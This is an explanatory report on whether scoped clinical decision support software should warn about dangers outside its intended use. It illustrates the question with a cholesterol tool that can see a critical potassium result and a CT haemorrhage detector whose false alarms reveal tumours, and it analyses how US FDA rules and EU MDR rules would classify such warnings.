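# When a Limited-Purpose Clinical Tool Detects a Danger Outside Its Scope: The Duty to Warn

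## Scoped clinical tools and the dangers they were not built to find

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information, reminders, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. The category is broad enough to include both a pop-up about a drug allergy and a program that moves a worrying brain scan up a radiologist's queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, and its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) repeats a list of CDS tools from an earlier federal report. The list includes computerised alerts, order sets, documentation templates and reference material.

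Many of these products are *scoped tools*, meaning decision support that the maker limits to stated conditions, patients, inputs and users. The records and images that such a tool reads cover far more than its job, and a blood test that a doctor ordered for one reason can show a more immediate threat to the patient's life. An *out-of-scope hazard* is a danger to the patient that the tool's data or output indicates but that its intended use or supporting evidence does not cover. The duty to warn concerns who, if anyone, should tell the clinician about such a hazard.

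### Why the scope is narrow

Clinical tools are limited in scope partly because the evidence for them covers only what they were tested to find. In November 2025 the FDA cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, software from the Canadian firm mlHealth 360 that looks for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage) on CT scans (FDA, 2025). The company tested it on 294 past scans from three US institutions, with neuroradiologists deciding which ones showed a bleed. The software flagged 86.7% of the scans with bleeding (sensitivity) and correctly left 88.7% of those without bleeding unflagged (specificity). These figures can't be used to work out how well it would find a tumour, because the test did not record tumours.

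Authorisation then follows the evidence. The maker states an *intended use*, on which the product's legal status depends, and the regulator permits the product only for that use. Scaida is for trained radiologists to use on head CT scans taken without contrast dye, in patients aged 22 or over. One company can hold different permissions in different places. AuntMinnie's *Annalise.ai software gets nod in Europe, Singapore* reported that the company's brain CT product for those markets detects up to 130 findings, by the company's account, while FDA's indications for its US trauma product list four kinds of bleeding.

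Hospitals often use imaging software through another company's platform, and the platform's terms may disclaim responsibility for the software's output. Nuance's product sheet *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage* (2024) states that Nuance's network gives access to findings but does not generate, review or approve them.

A tool's scope is often unclear. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) examined the intended-use statements of 139 AI products with a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. They looked for six elements: the medical indication, the body part, the patient population, the user, the setting and the way the product works. Seven statements had all six. Only 29 named a patient population, and 13 contained disclaimers that contradicted the product's claims. One chest X-ray tool, for example, listed suspected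 findings and their locations while disclaiming any use as a diagnostic device. The statements date from 2022, and some makers may have made theirs more precise since then. Still, a hospital that wants to know whether a hazard lies outside a tool's scope may find that the maker never defined that scope.

### Who stands between the software and the patient

The chain includes at least the developer, the hospital, the clinician and the patient. In 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main US professional body for radiologists, approved guidance on their responsibilities, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). In a preview text of that guidance, ACR expects developers to explain the intended use and encourages them to report why the software rejected an image. A governance group at the hospital or practice chooses, tests and monitors the tools, and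 legal staff advise on what the clearance covers and on *off-label* use, meaning use outside that clearance. Clinicians should understand the tool's inputs, outputs and weaknesses. The hospital or practice also has to consider whether outputs go straight into the patient's record or wait for a qualified person to review them, a choice that determines whether anyone reads an unexpected finding.

### Two running examples

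The first example, from FDA guidance, is software that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a doctor to consider, using the cholesterol levels and demographics in the patient's electronic record. Suppose a doctor opens it for a patient whose record also holds an unacknowledged potassium result of 6.9 mmol/L from that morning.

Potassium helps control the heart's electrical rhythm, and a sudden excess (*hyperkalaemia*) can cause a dangerous rhythm or stop the heart, according to the review *Rethinking Potassium Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*. That review classes levels of 6.0 mmol/L and above as severe, while the resuscitation poster *Emergency Treatment of Hyperkalaemia* sets the threshold at 6.5 and calls for emergency treatment from there. A result of 6.9 is severe by either definition. In Chinese emergency department data, *The impact of hyperkalemia on ICU admission and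 mortality* linked levels between 6.5 and 7 to about six times the odds of death in the emergency room. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 17, because only 27 of the 381 patients with hyperkalaemia died in hospital.

The potassium reading might also be wrong. The poster tells staff to exclude pseudohyperkalaemia, in which potassium is high in the blood sample but not in the patient. The first safeguard against a missed result is also the laboratory, rather than the cholesterol tool. Scotland Audit Group's *Critical results communication* notes that laboratories following the international standard ISO 15189 must have a system for communicating critical results to clinical teams. *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026) sets out best practice for doing this in the UK. In the example, the laboratory's system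 has failed or is running late.

The second example is software with an authorisation like Scaida's, for brain haemorrhage on CT and nothing else, which gives a signal suggesting a tumour. This can happen because some tumours are dense and look like blood on a scan. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* traced 16 of a haemorrhage tool's 101 false alarms on emergency scans to dense masses inside the skull. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tumours accounted for 7 of 46 false alarms. Both studies correctly counted these flags as errors because there was no bleed, but a doctor would still want to know about the masses.

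A radiologist will read the CT scan whatever the software does, because under FDA's clearance Scaida removes no case from the queue and radiologists must still view the full images. The potassium result may get no such second review. It is also more trustworthy than the tumour signal, because it came from a laboratory instrument designed to measure potassium, while the tumour signal came from software that nobody tested on tumours.

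### Four ways to be out of scope

The plainest kind of out-of-scope danger is *another condition*, such as a dangerous potassium level when the tool helps choose a cholesterol drug, or a tumour when it detects haemorrhages. Some makers spell this out. The FDA record for another bleed detector, CuraRad-ICH, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, excludes drawing attention to "anomalies other than acute ICH" (intracranial haemorrhage). Radiologists use a related term, incidental finding, which RSNA's *AI Helps Identify Incidental Findings* defines as a finding unrelated to the original purpose of the exam. An out-of-scope finding is not always incidental. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a tumour, the tumour is not incidental, but it is still outside the haemorrhage tool's scope.

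A patient can also be outside a tool's scope even when the condition is within it. Suppose a hospital runs Scaida on a 15-year-old and the software flags a bleed. Scaida is designed to detect bleeds, but it is not authorised for patients that age. Such limits matter because, as *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* warns, performance can suffer for children and other groups when they are scarce in the training data.

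A tool's alerts are less likely to be correct in a group where the condition is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* tested a haemorrhage tool on 495 scans of patients who had just had a stroke treated from inside the blood vessel. Sensitivity was 95.9%, specificity was 84.6%, and the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, was 80.4%. But 197 of the scans, about 40%, showed bleeding. If the same tool were used in a group where only 2% of scans did, then in 1,000 scans it would correctly flag about 19 of the 20 bleeds and wrongly flag about 151 of the other 980 scans, so only 11% of its alerts would be correct.

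A tool can also receive the wrong *type of input*. Scaida's clearance covers CT scans without contrast dye. Dye and fresh blood both look bright on CT, so a flag on a contrast scan sent by mistake is hard to interpret, though the patient may still be bleeding.

Finally, a tool can stay within all those limits and still produce a signal whose accuracy nobody has tested. Scaida's clearance covers five subtypes of haemorrhage, but the product only flags a suspected bleed, and its published accuracy is for bleeding as a whole. If similar software also computed a subtype internally, and that subtype pointed to a more urgent kind of bleed, a radiologist would have no error rate to judge it by.

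A hazard can belong to several of these categories. The tumour signal both concerns another condition and is untested. The potassium result also concerns another condition, but the laboratory's measurement is about as well tested as anything in the record. A finding can therefore be out of scope without being unreliable, and an argument for silence based on unreliability is much weaker in the potassium case.

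### What it means for software to "detect" something

People use the word for at least three different events, and the reason to warn changes with each.

Sometimes the *data only passes through the tool*. The cholesterol tool requests the morning's blood results, takes the cholesterol values and discards the rest, without comparing the potassium value of 6.9 with anything. Neither the company nor the doctor learned of the danger from the tool, so any complaint has to be about its design, namely that the developer could have added a check and didn't. This complaint has some force for potassium, because a simple cut-off would mostly suffice. In the same guidance, FDA describes software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, so such checks are not unusual. But it is hard to know where to stop, because the same reasoning would have the developer check sodium,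 then haemoglobin, then everything else in the record.

In other cases, the tool *calculates a score above the cut-off but doesn't display it*. A developer might train one model to detect a hundred findings and, in a country where the regulator has authorised only four, hide the rest. Choosing to suppress a result is harder to defend than never having looked for it. But a raw score can't be read as a probability until someone has tested it on patients. Before then, a tumour score of 0.7 might mean a tumour in seven cases out of ten or in one out of fifty. A score above the cut-off is therefore a good reason for the developer to find out what it means, but a weaker reason to interrupt a doctor with it today.

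The third possibility is an *explicit finding*, such as the words "possible mass" in a report, a results panel or a file that staff can open. Withholding it means withholding a statement about a particular patient, and the case for passing it on comes close to a clinician's ordinary duty to report what they have seen. The ACR Bulletin (2023) describes a discussion of this situation among radiology leaders and AI experts at Emory University in Atlanta. Most agreed that in ongoing care the responsibility to report an incidental finding is the same with AI as without it, and that a physician should review each finding and communicate it as needed. They took a different view of AI that researchers or administrators run over thousands of old scans, where reviewing every finding may be impractical. They reached no clear agreement on whether to keep outputs that a radiologist had rejected. These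 opinions come from a single department.

When a tool flags a tumour as a bleed, the case is hard to classify because the tool reports the finding explicitly but mislabels it. The alarm brings the radiologist to the scan sooner, but someone who checks only for blood may dismiss it.

### Warnings, notices and recommendations

A *hazard warning* is a message that this patient may be in danger. A *limitation notice* states what the tool does not check. A treatment recommendation proposes what to do. In the two examples they might read like this:

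| Message | Cholesterol tool | Haemorrhage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard warning | Potassium 6.9 mmol/L, not acknowledged. Please review urgently. | Possible mass on this scan. Accuracy unknown. |
| Limitation notice | This tool does not check potassium. | This tool looks only for bleeding. |
| Treatment recommendation | Give intravenous calcium. | Refer to neurosurgery. |

The developer can write a limitation notice before the tool has processed any patient's data, and the notice is the same for every patient. FDA (2026) cleared a later Annalise product for acute infarct, brain tissue that has died for lack of blood, with a caution that the absence of a notification does not mean that infarct "is excluded". Such notices address *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on software, which includes failing to act because it gave no prompt. A doctor who wrongly believes that the cholesterol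 tool screens all the blood results may be reassured when it raises no alert. The notice corrects that belief, but the doctor cannot learn from it that this patient's heart may stop.

After the cholesterol tool has given a few potassium warnings, a doctor might reasonably start to expect one about sodium too. A developer who adds a warning therefore probably needs a notice of the tool's limits more than before.

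Recommendations require far more knowledge than either. Staff following the resuscitation poster assess the patient, record an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and rule out a false reading, but the cholesterol tool has done none of this. The line between a recommendation and a warning is still blurry, since "please review urgently" is already a request for action.

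### The question in three parts

The first legal question is whether adding a warning changes how regulators classify a tool designed for something else. The second is who could be liable for negligence, which requires a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person. It is far from obvious whether a developer who promised only a list of cholesterol drugs has that duty regarding potassium, or how responsibility is divided between the developer, the hospital and the doctor.

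The ethical question is whether someone with access to information about a grave danger is obliged to pass it on when doing so takes little effort, even though nobody asked them to look. Patients have an interest in being warned, but also interests that weigh against it. *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, an interview study, raises the patient's right not to know and the risk that a test for one complaint becomes screening for others without consent.

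In practice, a warning helps only if it is right often enough and reaches someone who can act. It also must not add so much to *alert fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many low-value alerts, that the same doctor misses the next alert.

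## How US law classifies a warning

Software that a company sells to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in the United States. The company must follow FDA's device rules and often needs permission before selling it. In December 2016, Congress removed some software from the device category through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1)(E) covers clinical decision support (CDS). Software that meets its four criteria is *non-device CDS*, and FDA does not regulate it as a device.

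The law classifies each function of a product separately. The cholesterol tool's list of drugs is one function and a new potassium warning would be another, so the list could stay exempt while the warning was classified as a device.

FDA has published guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, so a company may take a different approach if it satisfies the statute, and a court could interpret the statute differently.

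### The four criteria

Software fails Criterion 1 if its maker intends it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from equipment that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body. A CT scan is an image, and an electrocardiogram trace is a pattern. Software that converts a laboratory instrument's electrical signal into a potassium level fails the criterion, but software that reads the potassium level from the patient's record does not.

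Repeated measurements are harder to classify. FDA treats a series of troponin readings over 24 hours (troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) as a pattern, so software that uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device. Yet FDA lists a function that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel (a set of blood tests that includes potassium) as non-device. In an October 2022 webinar, an FDA official declined to name a cut-off but offered a rule of thumb based on whether clinicians would normally exchange the information in a hallway conversation.

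Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. FDA used to limit patient information to what clinicians normally discuss. The 2026 text requires only that well-accepted sources support the information's relevance to care and that a reader can understand it in context. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcome this as a broader reading in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law blog's comparison of the two versions. FDA generally counts a device's results as medical information only if their use is consistent with the device's official labelling, a condition that matters later for the tumour signal.

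Under criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. FDA takes this to mean offering options, and excludes software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive or replaces the professional's judgement. Advice to patients also fails the criterion, so if the cholesterol tool sent its potassium warning to the patient's phone, the warning would be a device function however it was worded.

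Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that makers state the tool's purpose, users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. But FDA does not think disclosure is enough when a decision is *time-critical*, meaning too urgent for the clinician to check the basis for the recommendation.

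A function that meets all four criteria can still lose its exemption. The statute lets the government bring it back under device regulation, after notice and a comment period, if it finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in 2026

In its 2022 guidance, FDA read criterion 3 strictly. A function failed if it produced one answer instead of a list, gave a risk score for a specific disease, or told the doctor that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a condition. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned against that guidance in February 2023. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) reports that FDA rejected the petition in January 2025, arguing in part that the statute refers to "recommendations" in the plural.

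A year later FDA relaxed some of the positions it had just defended, without a comment period, as National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) points out. It now applies *enforcement discretion*, a stated choice not to enforce requirements that legally apply, to software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other three criteria. FDA still considers these functions to be devices under the law, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that it could withdraw the discretion. The law firm Covington points out that FDA also hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

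The other change concerns time-critical use, which in 2022 counted against software under both criterion 3 and criterion 4. The 2026 revision removed it from FDA's reading of criterion 3 but kept it under criterion 4. The 6 January version still contained a stray reference to it under criterion 3, which National Law Review pointed out and FDA removed on 29 January.

That deletion changes very little for the maker of an urgent warning. Enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of criterion 3, so it does not help a function that fails criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. FDA gives the example of a score that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The score qualifies for enforcement discretion, but it would not if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

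Commentators disagree about how much this allows in acute care. Covington concludes that FDA's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, thinks that even fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients may now escape device status. FDA staff gave each view some support at a public session in March 2026, transcribed as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They confirmed that the 24-hour score fails criterion 4 because the doctor has too little time to consider its basis. They added that an acute setting does not by itself make software a device, and that some recommendations about harm within 24 hours could pass. FDA has therefore set no fixed time cutoff.

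### Drug alerts and sepsis alarms

FDA's examples show that a warning can concern a deadly danger and still be exempt. The non-device list includes notices about drug interactions and drug allergies, provided that they also meet criterion 4. It also includes a notice that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta-blocker, and a flag for low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. The device list includes software that analyses a patient's record to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and raises an alarm. (Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's organs.) FDA finds that this alarm fails criterion 3 or 4 because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

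Digoxin also appears on the device list. Software is a device function if it uses symptoms and a blood level to judge whether a patient has digoxin poisoning, then indicates the antidote for those at high risk. Delay may harm a poisoned patient. The potassium flag involves the same drug and possibly the same patient, but it arrives while the doctor is still deciding whether to prescribe, so the doctor can take time to consider it without harm to the patient.

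Drug alerts also mostly match recorded facts against a published list, whereas a sepsis alarm infers a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. That difference seems important too, but FDA doesn't say how much it matters compared with urgency. This makes the potassium example hard to classify, because a result of 6.9 mmol/L is a recorded fact that needs almost no inference but is also an emergency.

### One potassium result, three wordings

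If the maker of the cholesterol tool decides to mention the result, the tool could repeat the laboratory's own flag, list follow-up options, or sound an alarm.

| | Repeated flag | Options list | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Potassium 6.9 mmol/L. HIGH (laboratory flag). | Potassium 6.9 mmol/L. Consider: repeat sample, electrocardiogram, call to kidney specialist. | Life-threatening hyperkalaemia. Treat now. |
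| Criterion 1: inputs | Met | Met | Met |
| Criterion 2: medical information | Met | Met | Met |
| Criterion 3: recommendations | No recommendation to assess | Met | Not met |
| Criterion 4: independent review | No recommendation to assess | Open | Probably not met |
| Likely status | Not a device, under a separate exclusion | Open | Device |

All three messages use one finished laboratory result from the record, and FDA gives such a result as an example of medical information. If the maker added a trend line built from many readings, the tool could also fail criterion 1.

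The *repeated flag* contains no recommendation, so it fits the four criteria poorly, but it doesn't need to meet them. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides for the March session, lists five kinds of software that Congress excluded from the device definition. One is software for transferring, storing or displaying data and results. This exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(D), doesn't apply if the maker intends the software to interpret or analyse the results. The repeated flag copies the word "high" from the laboratory's report, so the interpretation is the laboratory's.

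The classification is less clear when the tool does more than copy results. A program that picks the potassium out of forty results, detects that no one has acknowledged it and puts it at the top of the screen has ranked it as more important than the rest. FDA staff said in March that the statute doesn't explicitly exempt functions that generate alerts or prioritise information about patients. A message such as "Potassium 6.9 mmol/L, not acknowledged. Please review urgently" is harder to classify than the flag alone, and the word "urgently" weakens the maker's case for exemption. The digoxin example gives that case some support because it also covers results outside a range that the laboratory set in advance. But in that example a prescription triggers the flag, and low potassium matters because it makes digoxin more dangerous, whereas high potassium has no such link to choosing a cholesterol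 drug.

The *options list* looks safer, because FDA accepts lists of next steps under criterion 3. It also resembles the metabolic panel example, in which software reads the daily results and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. But the list could fail criterion 4. A potassium level of 6.9 calls for emergency treatment, so FDA could decide that the list supports a time-critical decision, even with the word "consider" added.

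The maker can reasonably reply that the statute requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and the basis here is one number and one published threshold, which a doctor can compare in a few seconds. Checking a sepsis score built from a dozen measurements, by contrast, might take longer than the patient can wait. At the March session, FDA staff framed the question as whether the doctor has enough time to consider the basis, which gives the maker's argument some support, but FDA has published no example that settles the question.

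The *alarm* is the clearest of the three. It reads the record, identifies a life-threatening condition and alerts a professional, as the stroke and sepsis alarm does. The maker could repeat the argument that a potassium cut-off is quick to check. But reported electrocardiogram findings and blood results are fairly simple too, and FDA classes a function that checks them for possible heart attacks as a device. The words "treat now" weaken the maker's case further, because staff should first rule out a false reading. An alarm that asked the doctor to check the patient would be easier to defend, though I doubt many companies would rely on that defence without asking FDA first.

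For questions about how a warning is classified, FDA staff suggest emailing the agency's digital health team, filing a formal request for a device determination (a 513(g) request), or arranging a discussion before any application (a Q-Submission).

### What one alarm does to an exempt product

Classifying the potassium alarm as a device function would not make the list of cholesterol drugs one. When a product has both device and exempt functions, section 520(o)(2) of the Act forbids FDA to regulate the exempt function as a device. FDA may still examine how the exempt function affects the device function, and the guidance refers makers to a separate policy on products with several functions.

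For the cholesterol tool, FDA could ask whether the drug list interferes with the alarm, such as by covering it with a full-screen list or delaying it with a slow database query. The alarm would not give FDA a reason to demand trials showing that the tool picks the right statin.

A company that sells only exempt software has no device obligations, but adding a one-line warning about potassium can create a considerable regulatory burden. If the warning is a device function, the company will usually have to register with FDA, run a quality system that meets FDA's rules and report serious injuries linked to the device. It may also need clearance before launch.

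### The haemorrhage detector and its tumour

The haemorrhage detector analyses CT scans, so it fails criterion 1, and no rewording of "possible mass" would make that output exempt. Enforcement discretion can't help either. Its maker needs to know whether the existing clearance covers a new message.

FDA clears products like Scaida through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the maker needs a new clearance before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A "possible mass" message probably qualifies on both grounds, because it adds a disease for which FDA has seen no test results and exposes patients to a new type of false alarm. The maker would have to test the software on scans with and without tumours, much as it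 did for bleeding. If no product with the same intended use were on the market, the maker might need to use the *De Novo* process for new types of device.

The same reasoning applies to a tumour score that the software already calculates but hides. Showing the score to radiologists counts as a change even if the maker doesn't alter the model. A limitation notice such as "This tool looks only for bleeding" is unlikely to need a new clearance, because it adds no finding and makes no new claim.

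A maker can also remove a useful warning by improving its product. Suppose it retrains bleed-detection software to stop mistaking dense tumours for blood. The false alarm rate falls, and FDA may want evidence that the software still detects bleeds. Nobody will ask whether radiologists now find some tumours later because the software no longer flags them.

FDA can approve some future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes each change the maker expects to make, how the maker will develop and test it, and what the risks are. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. Typical candidates are retraining on more scans to catch more bleeds and adding support for another manufacturer's scanner. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a haemorrhage detector could hardly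 turn it into a tumour detector. Extending the software to 15-year-olds is more borderline, since the maker could specify beforehand how it would test the software on younger patients.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime and draft guidance on generative AI. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in August.

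The policy on products with several functions does little to exempt the tumour message, because detecting bleeds and detecting tumours are both device functions and FDA would review both. It is more useful for software that works from the radiologist's report. FDA counts the written report as medical information, so once a radiologist has typed "mass", a separate function could list follow-up options and remain exempt. The case for exemption would be weaker if that function used the detector's own "possible mass" output as input, because tumours are outside the detector's labelling.

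### What a doctor may do that a maker may not

A radiologist who opens a scan because of a false bleed alarm and sees a mass does not need FDA's permission to order an MRI. Section 1006 of the Act protects a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. Doctors who use Scaida off-label on a 15-year-old rely on the same protection.

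That freedom belongs to the practitioner, who decides about one patient at a time. A maker that adds a tumour message changes the product for every customer, and FDA will hold it to the new intended use. FDA determines intended use from the maker's objective intent, and labelling, advertising and product design can all be evidence of that intent. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the maker's knowledge that doctors use a device off-label isn't enough by itself to create a new intended use. So if radiologists tell Scaida's maker that its alarms keep turning up tumours, the maker can listen and study the problem without changing the product's legal status, but advertising those findings in a brochure would risk creating a new intended use.

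Software that doctors build for themselves falls somewhere in between. At the 2022 FDA webinar, a participant from Harvard asked about a risk score that a clinician defines for personal use, possibly with a machine learning model. The official said to look first at a separate FDA policy on software that clinicians make for their own practice. A hospital that wanted its own potassium check might start there too, though a tool for a whole hospital may not count as software for one clinician's practice.

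### Do the rules discourage the most urgent warnings?

One uncomfortable result of this scheme is that a reminder about breast cancer screening can reach the doctor without FDA involvement, while an alarm about a patient who may die within hours needs device oversight. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition made a similar complaint in its 2023 petition. According to MedTech Dive, the coalition warned that the 2022 guidance could dissuade innovators and asked that urgency not automatically make software a device. The coalition also argued that FDA was exceeding its authority by trying to regulate clinical practice, according to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*.

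FDA draws the line because of automation bias. A doctor under time pressure can't weigh other information properly and is more likely to follow the software, even when it is wrong. If the potassium result of 6.9 came from a damaged blood sample and the doctor obeyed "treat now", the patient might receive insulin, a standard treatment for hyperkalaemia that can drive blood sugar dangerously low. Independent review is the safeguard that justifies leaving software unregulated, and it doesn't work when the doctor has no time to do it. I find this persuasive for software that makes a complicated inference or tells the doctor what to do.

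FDA's reasoning is stronger than its evidence. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the guidance supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. That is a fair criticism of the footnote, but it does not show that doctors under pressure are immune to the bias.

Software classified as a device can still be sold, but its maker must provide evidence for it. A company that sells sepsis alarms should be able to show how often they are right. Some developers treat clearance as part of their business and didn't mind the 2022 rules. MedTech Dive named Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions, among those that found the clarity helpful.

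The complaint is much stronger when it comes from the maker of the cholesterol tool. That company earns nothing from detecting hyperkalaemia, and adding the alarm may subject it to a full set of device obligations, while FDA has no objection to leaving the alarm out. The sensible commercial choice is therefore to give no warning, or to show a message bland enough to count as a display. FDA's argument is also weakest here, because a doctor can check a potassium value against a threshold almost immediately. Giving no warning also carries its own risk of automation bias, since a doctor may assume that the cholesterol tool would have flagged a dangerous potassium value.

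The rules may also affect how developers design the warnings they do build. At the 2022 webinar, a participant from Duke asked whether a developer could train an algorithm to predict further ahead, so that the doctor had time to read the literature and the decision was no longer time-critical. FDA did not specify a number of hours or days. Earlier warnings are often better, but the incentive to predict further ahead is bad if a developer replaces a reliable alert about the next two hours with a vague one about the next two days.

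Companies have an incentive to avoid incidental warnings, but its size is unknown. The coalition's claim does not show how many warnings companies have actually abandoned, because it was a prediction from a group with an interest in lighter regulation. The 2026 changes have since met part of the coalition's request on single recommendations.

### No duty to warn

Section 520(o) determines which software FDA regulates as a device. It does not require a maker to look for a hazard or to report one. FDA states that its guidance documents generally do not create legally enforceable responsibilities, and this guidance does not cover which requirements apply to software that is a device.

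FDA's guidance comes closest to the problem under criterion 4, where it recommends that the output mention unexpected input data and that the inputs not omit material information. But this advice concerns the basis for the tool's own recommendation. High potassium does not affect the choice of cholesterol drug, so the advice gives the maker no reason to include it. The tool can read the potassium value of 6.9, discard it and still meet all four criteria.

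Device makers must tell FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. Those reports go to the regulator after the harm has happened, so they don't warn the doctor who is looking at the cholesterol list today. Courts decide whether a maker's silence could be negligent, and an exemption from device regulation does not settle that question.

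## How European and British rules treat scope and foreseeable hazards

In the European Union, the cholesterol tool is a medical device even without a warning feature. EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support whose basis a doctor can review. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. It assigns the software to a risk class, which determines how much outside scrutiny the maker faces.

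### Intended purpose and the Snitem ruling

The MDR's term for intended use is *intended purpose*. It means the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its evaluation of the clinical evidence. As in the US, advertising can therefore widen a product's scope.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, applies the definition to software in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which it revised in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications but no substantive changes. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) still treated the revision as current in August 2026.

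MDCG expects the intended purpose statement to describe every medical function, and expects clinical evidence for every medical claim. BSI's *MDR clinical evaluation planning* adds that the statement should include only indications for which the maker can show that the benefits outweigh the risks. A maker with no data on tumours therefore can't offer tumour detection as an unofficial feature.

The leading court case concerned prescribing software. A French trade association, Snitem, and Philips France challenged a national rule that required such software to have French certification. France's highest administrative court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). According to Portolano Cavallo's *EUCJ's ruling on the classification of software as medical devices* (2017), the court held that software is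 a medical device if at least one function uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. It is a device "in respect of that function", even if it does not act directly in or on the body. Agence Europe's *Court says medical prescription support software are medical devices* reports that, as Snitem wanted, national certification rules cannot block the sale of such software once it has a CE mark.

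The court was interpreting the directive that the MDR later replaced, but the MDCG's guidance follows the same approach. Because the FDA can exempt drug interaction notices, the same alert may be a device in the EU but not in the United States.

Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a manufacturer considers the risk of harm only when working out a device's class, after it has established that its software is a medical device.

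### How Rule 11 sets the class

The MDR has four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Makers certify class I software themselves. For any higher class, they need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. Class III devices also require a clinical investigation, with some exceptions, according to *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies.

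Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is class I.

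Almost any medical decision could kill someone if enough went wrong, so a literal reading would put a great deal of software in class III. MDCG offers a table to help makers apply the rule, based on how ill the patient is and how much the decision depends on the software:

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
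| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The column headings come from an international regulators' forum, whose definitions COCIR reproduces. Software *drives* management if it helps with a diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or identifies early signs of disease. It merely *informs* management if its information will not trigger action immediately or in the near term.

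### The two examples in Europe

The cholesterol tool's list of drugs resembles one of MDCG's class IIa examples, software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor. The potassium warning is harder to classify because its class depends on the wording. "Life-threatening hyperkalaemia. Treat now" both diagnoses and directs treatment in a critical situation, which suggests class III under the table. "Please review urgently" probably drives management, which gives IIb. A list of follow-up options also seems closer to IIb, because showing a doctor a potassium of 6.9 mmol/L is meant to prompt action soon. It would be IIa only if it informed the doctor without prompting such action.

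If a function uses only laboratory test results, MDCG puts it under a separate law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has its own classes from A to D. A stand-alone potassium alarm would fall under the IVDR, probably in class C, because acting on a false reading could endanger the patient's life. The drug list also depends heavily on laboratory values, so its maker would need to determine which law applies before relying on Rule 11.

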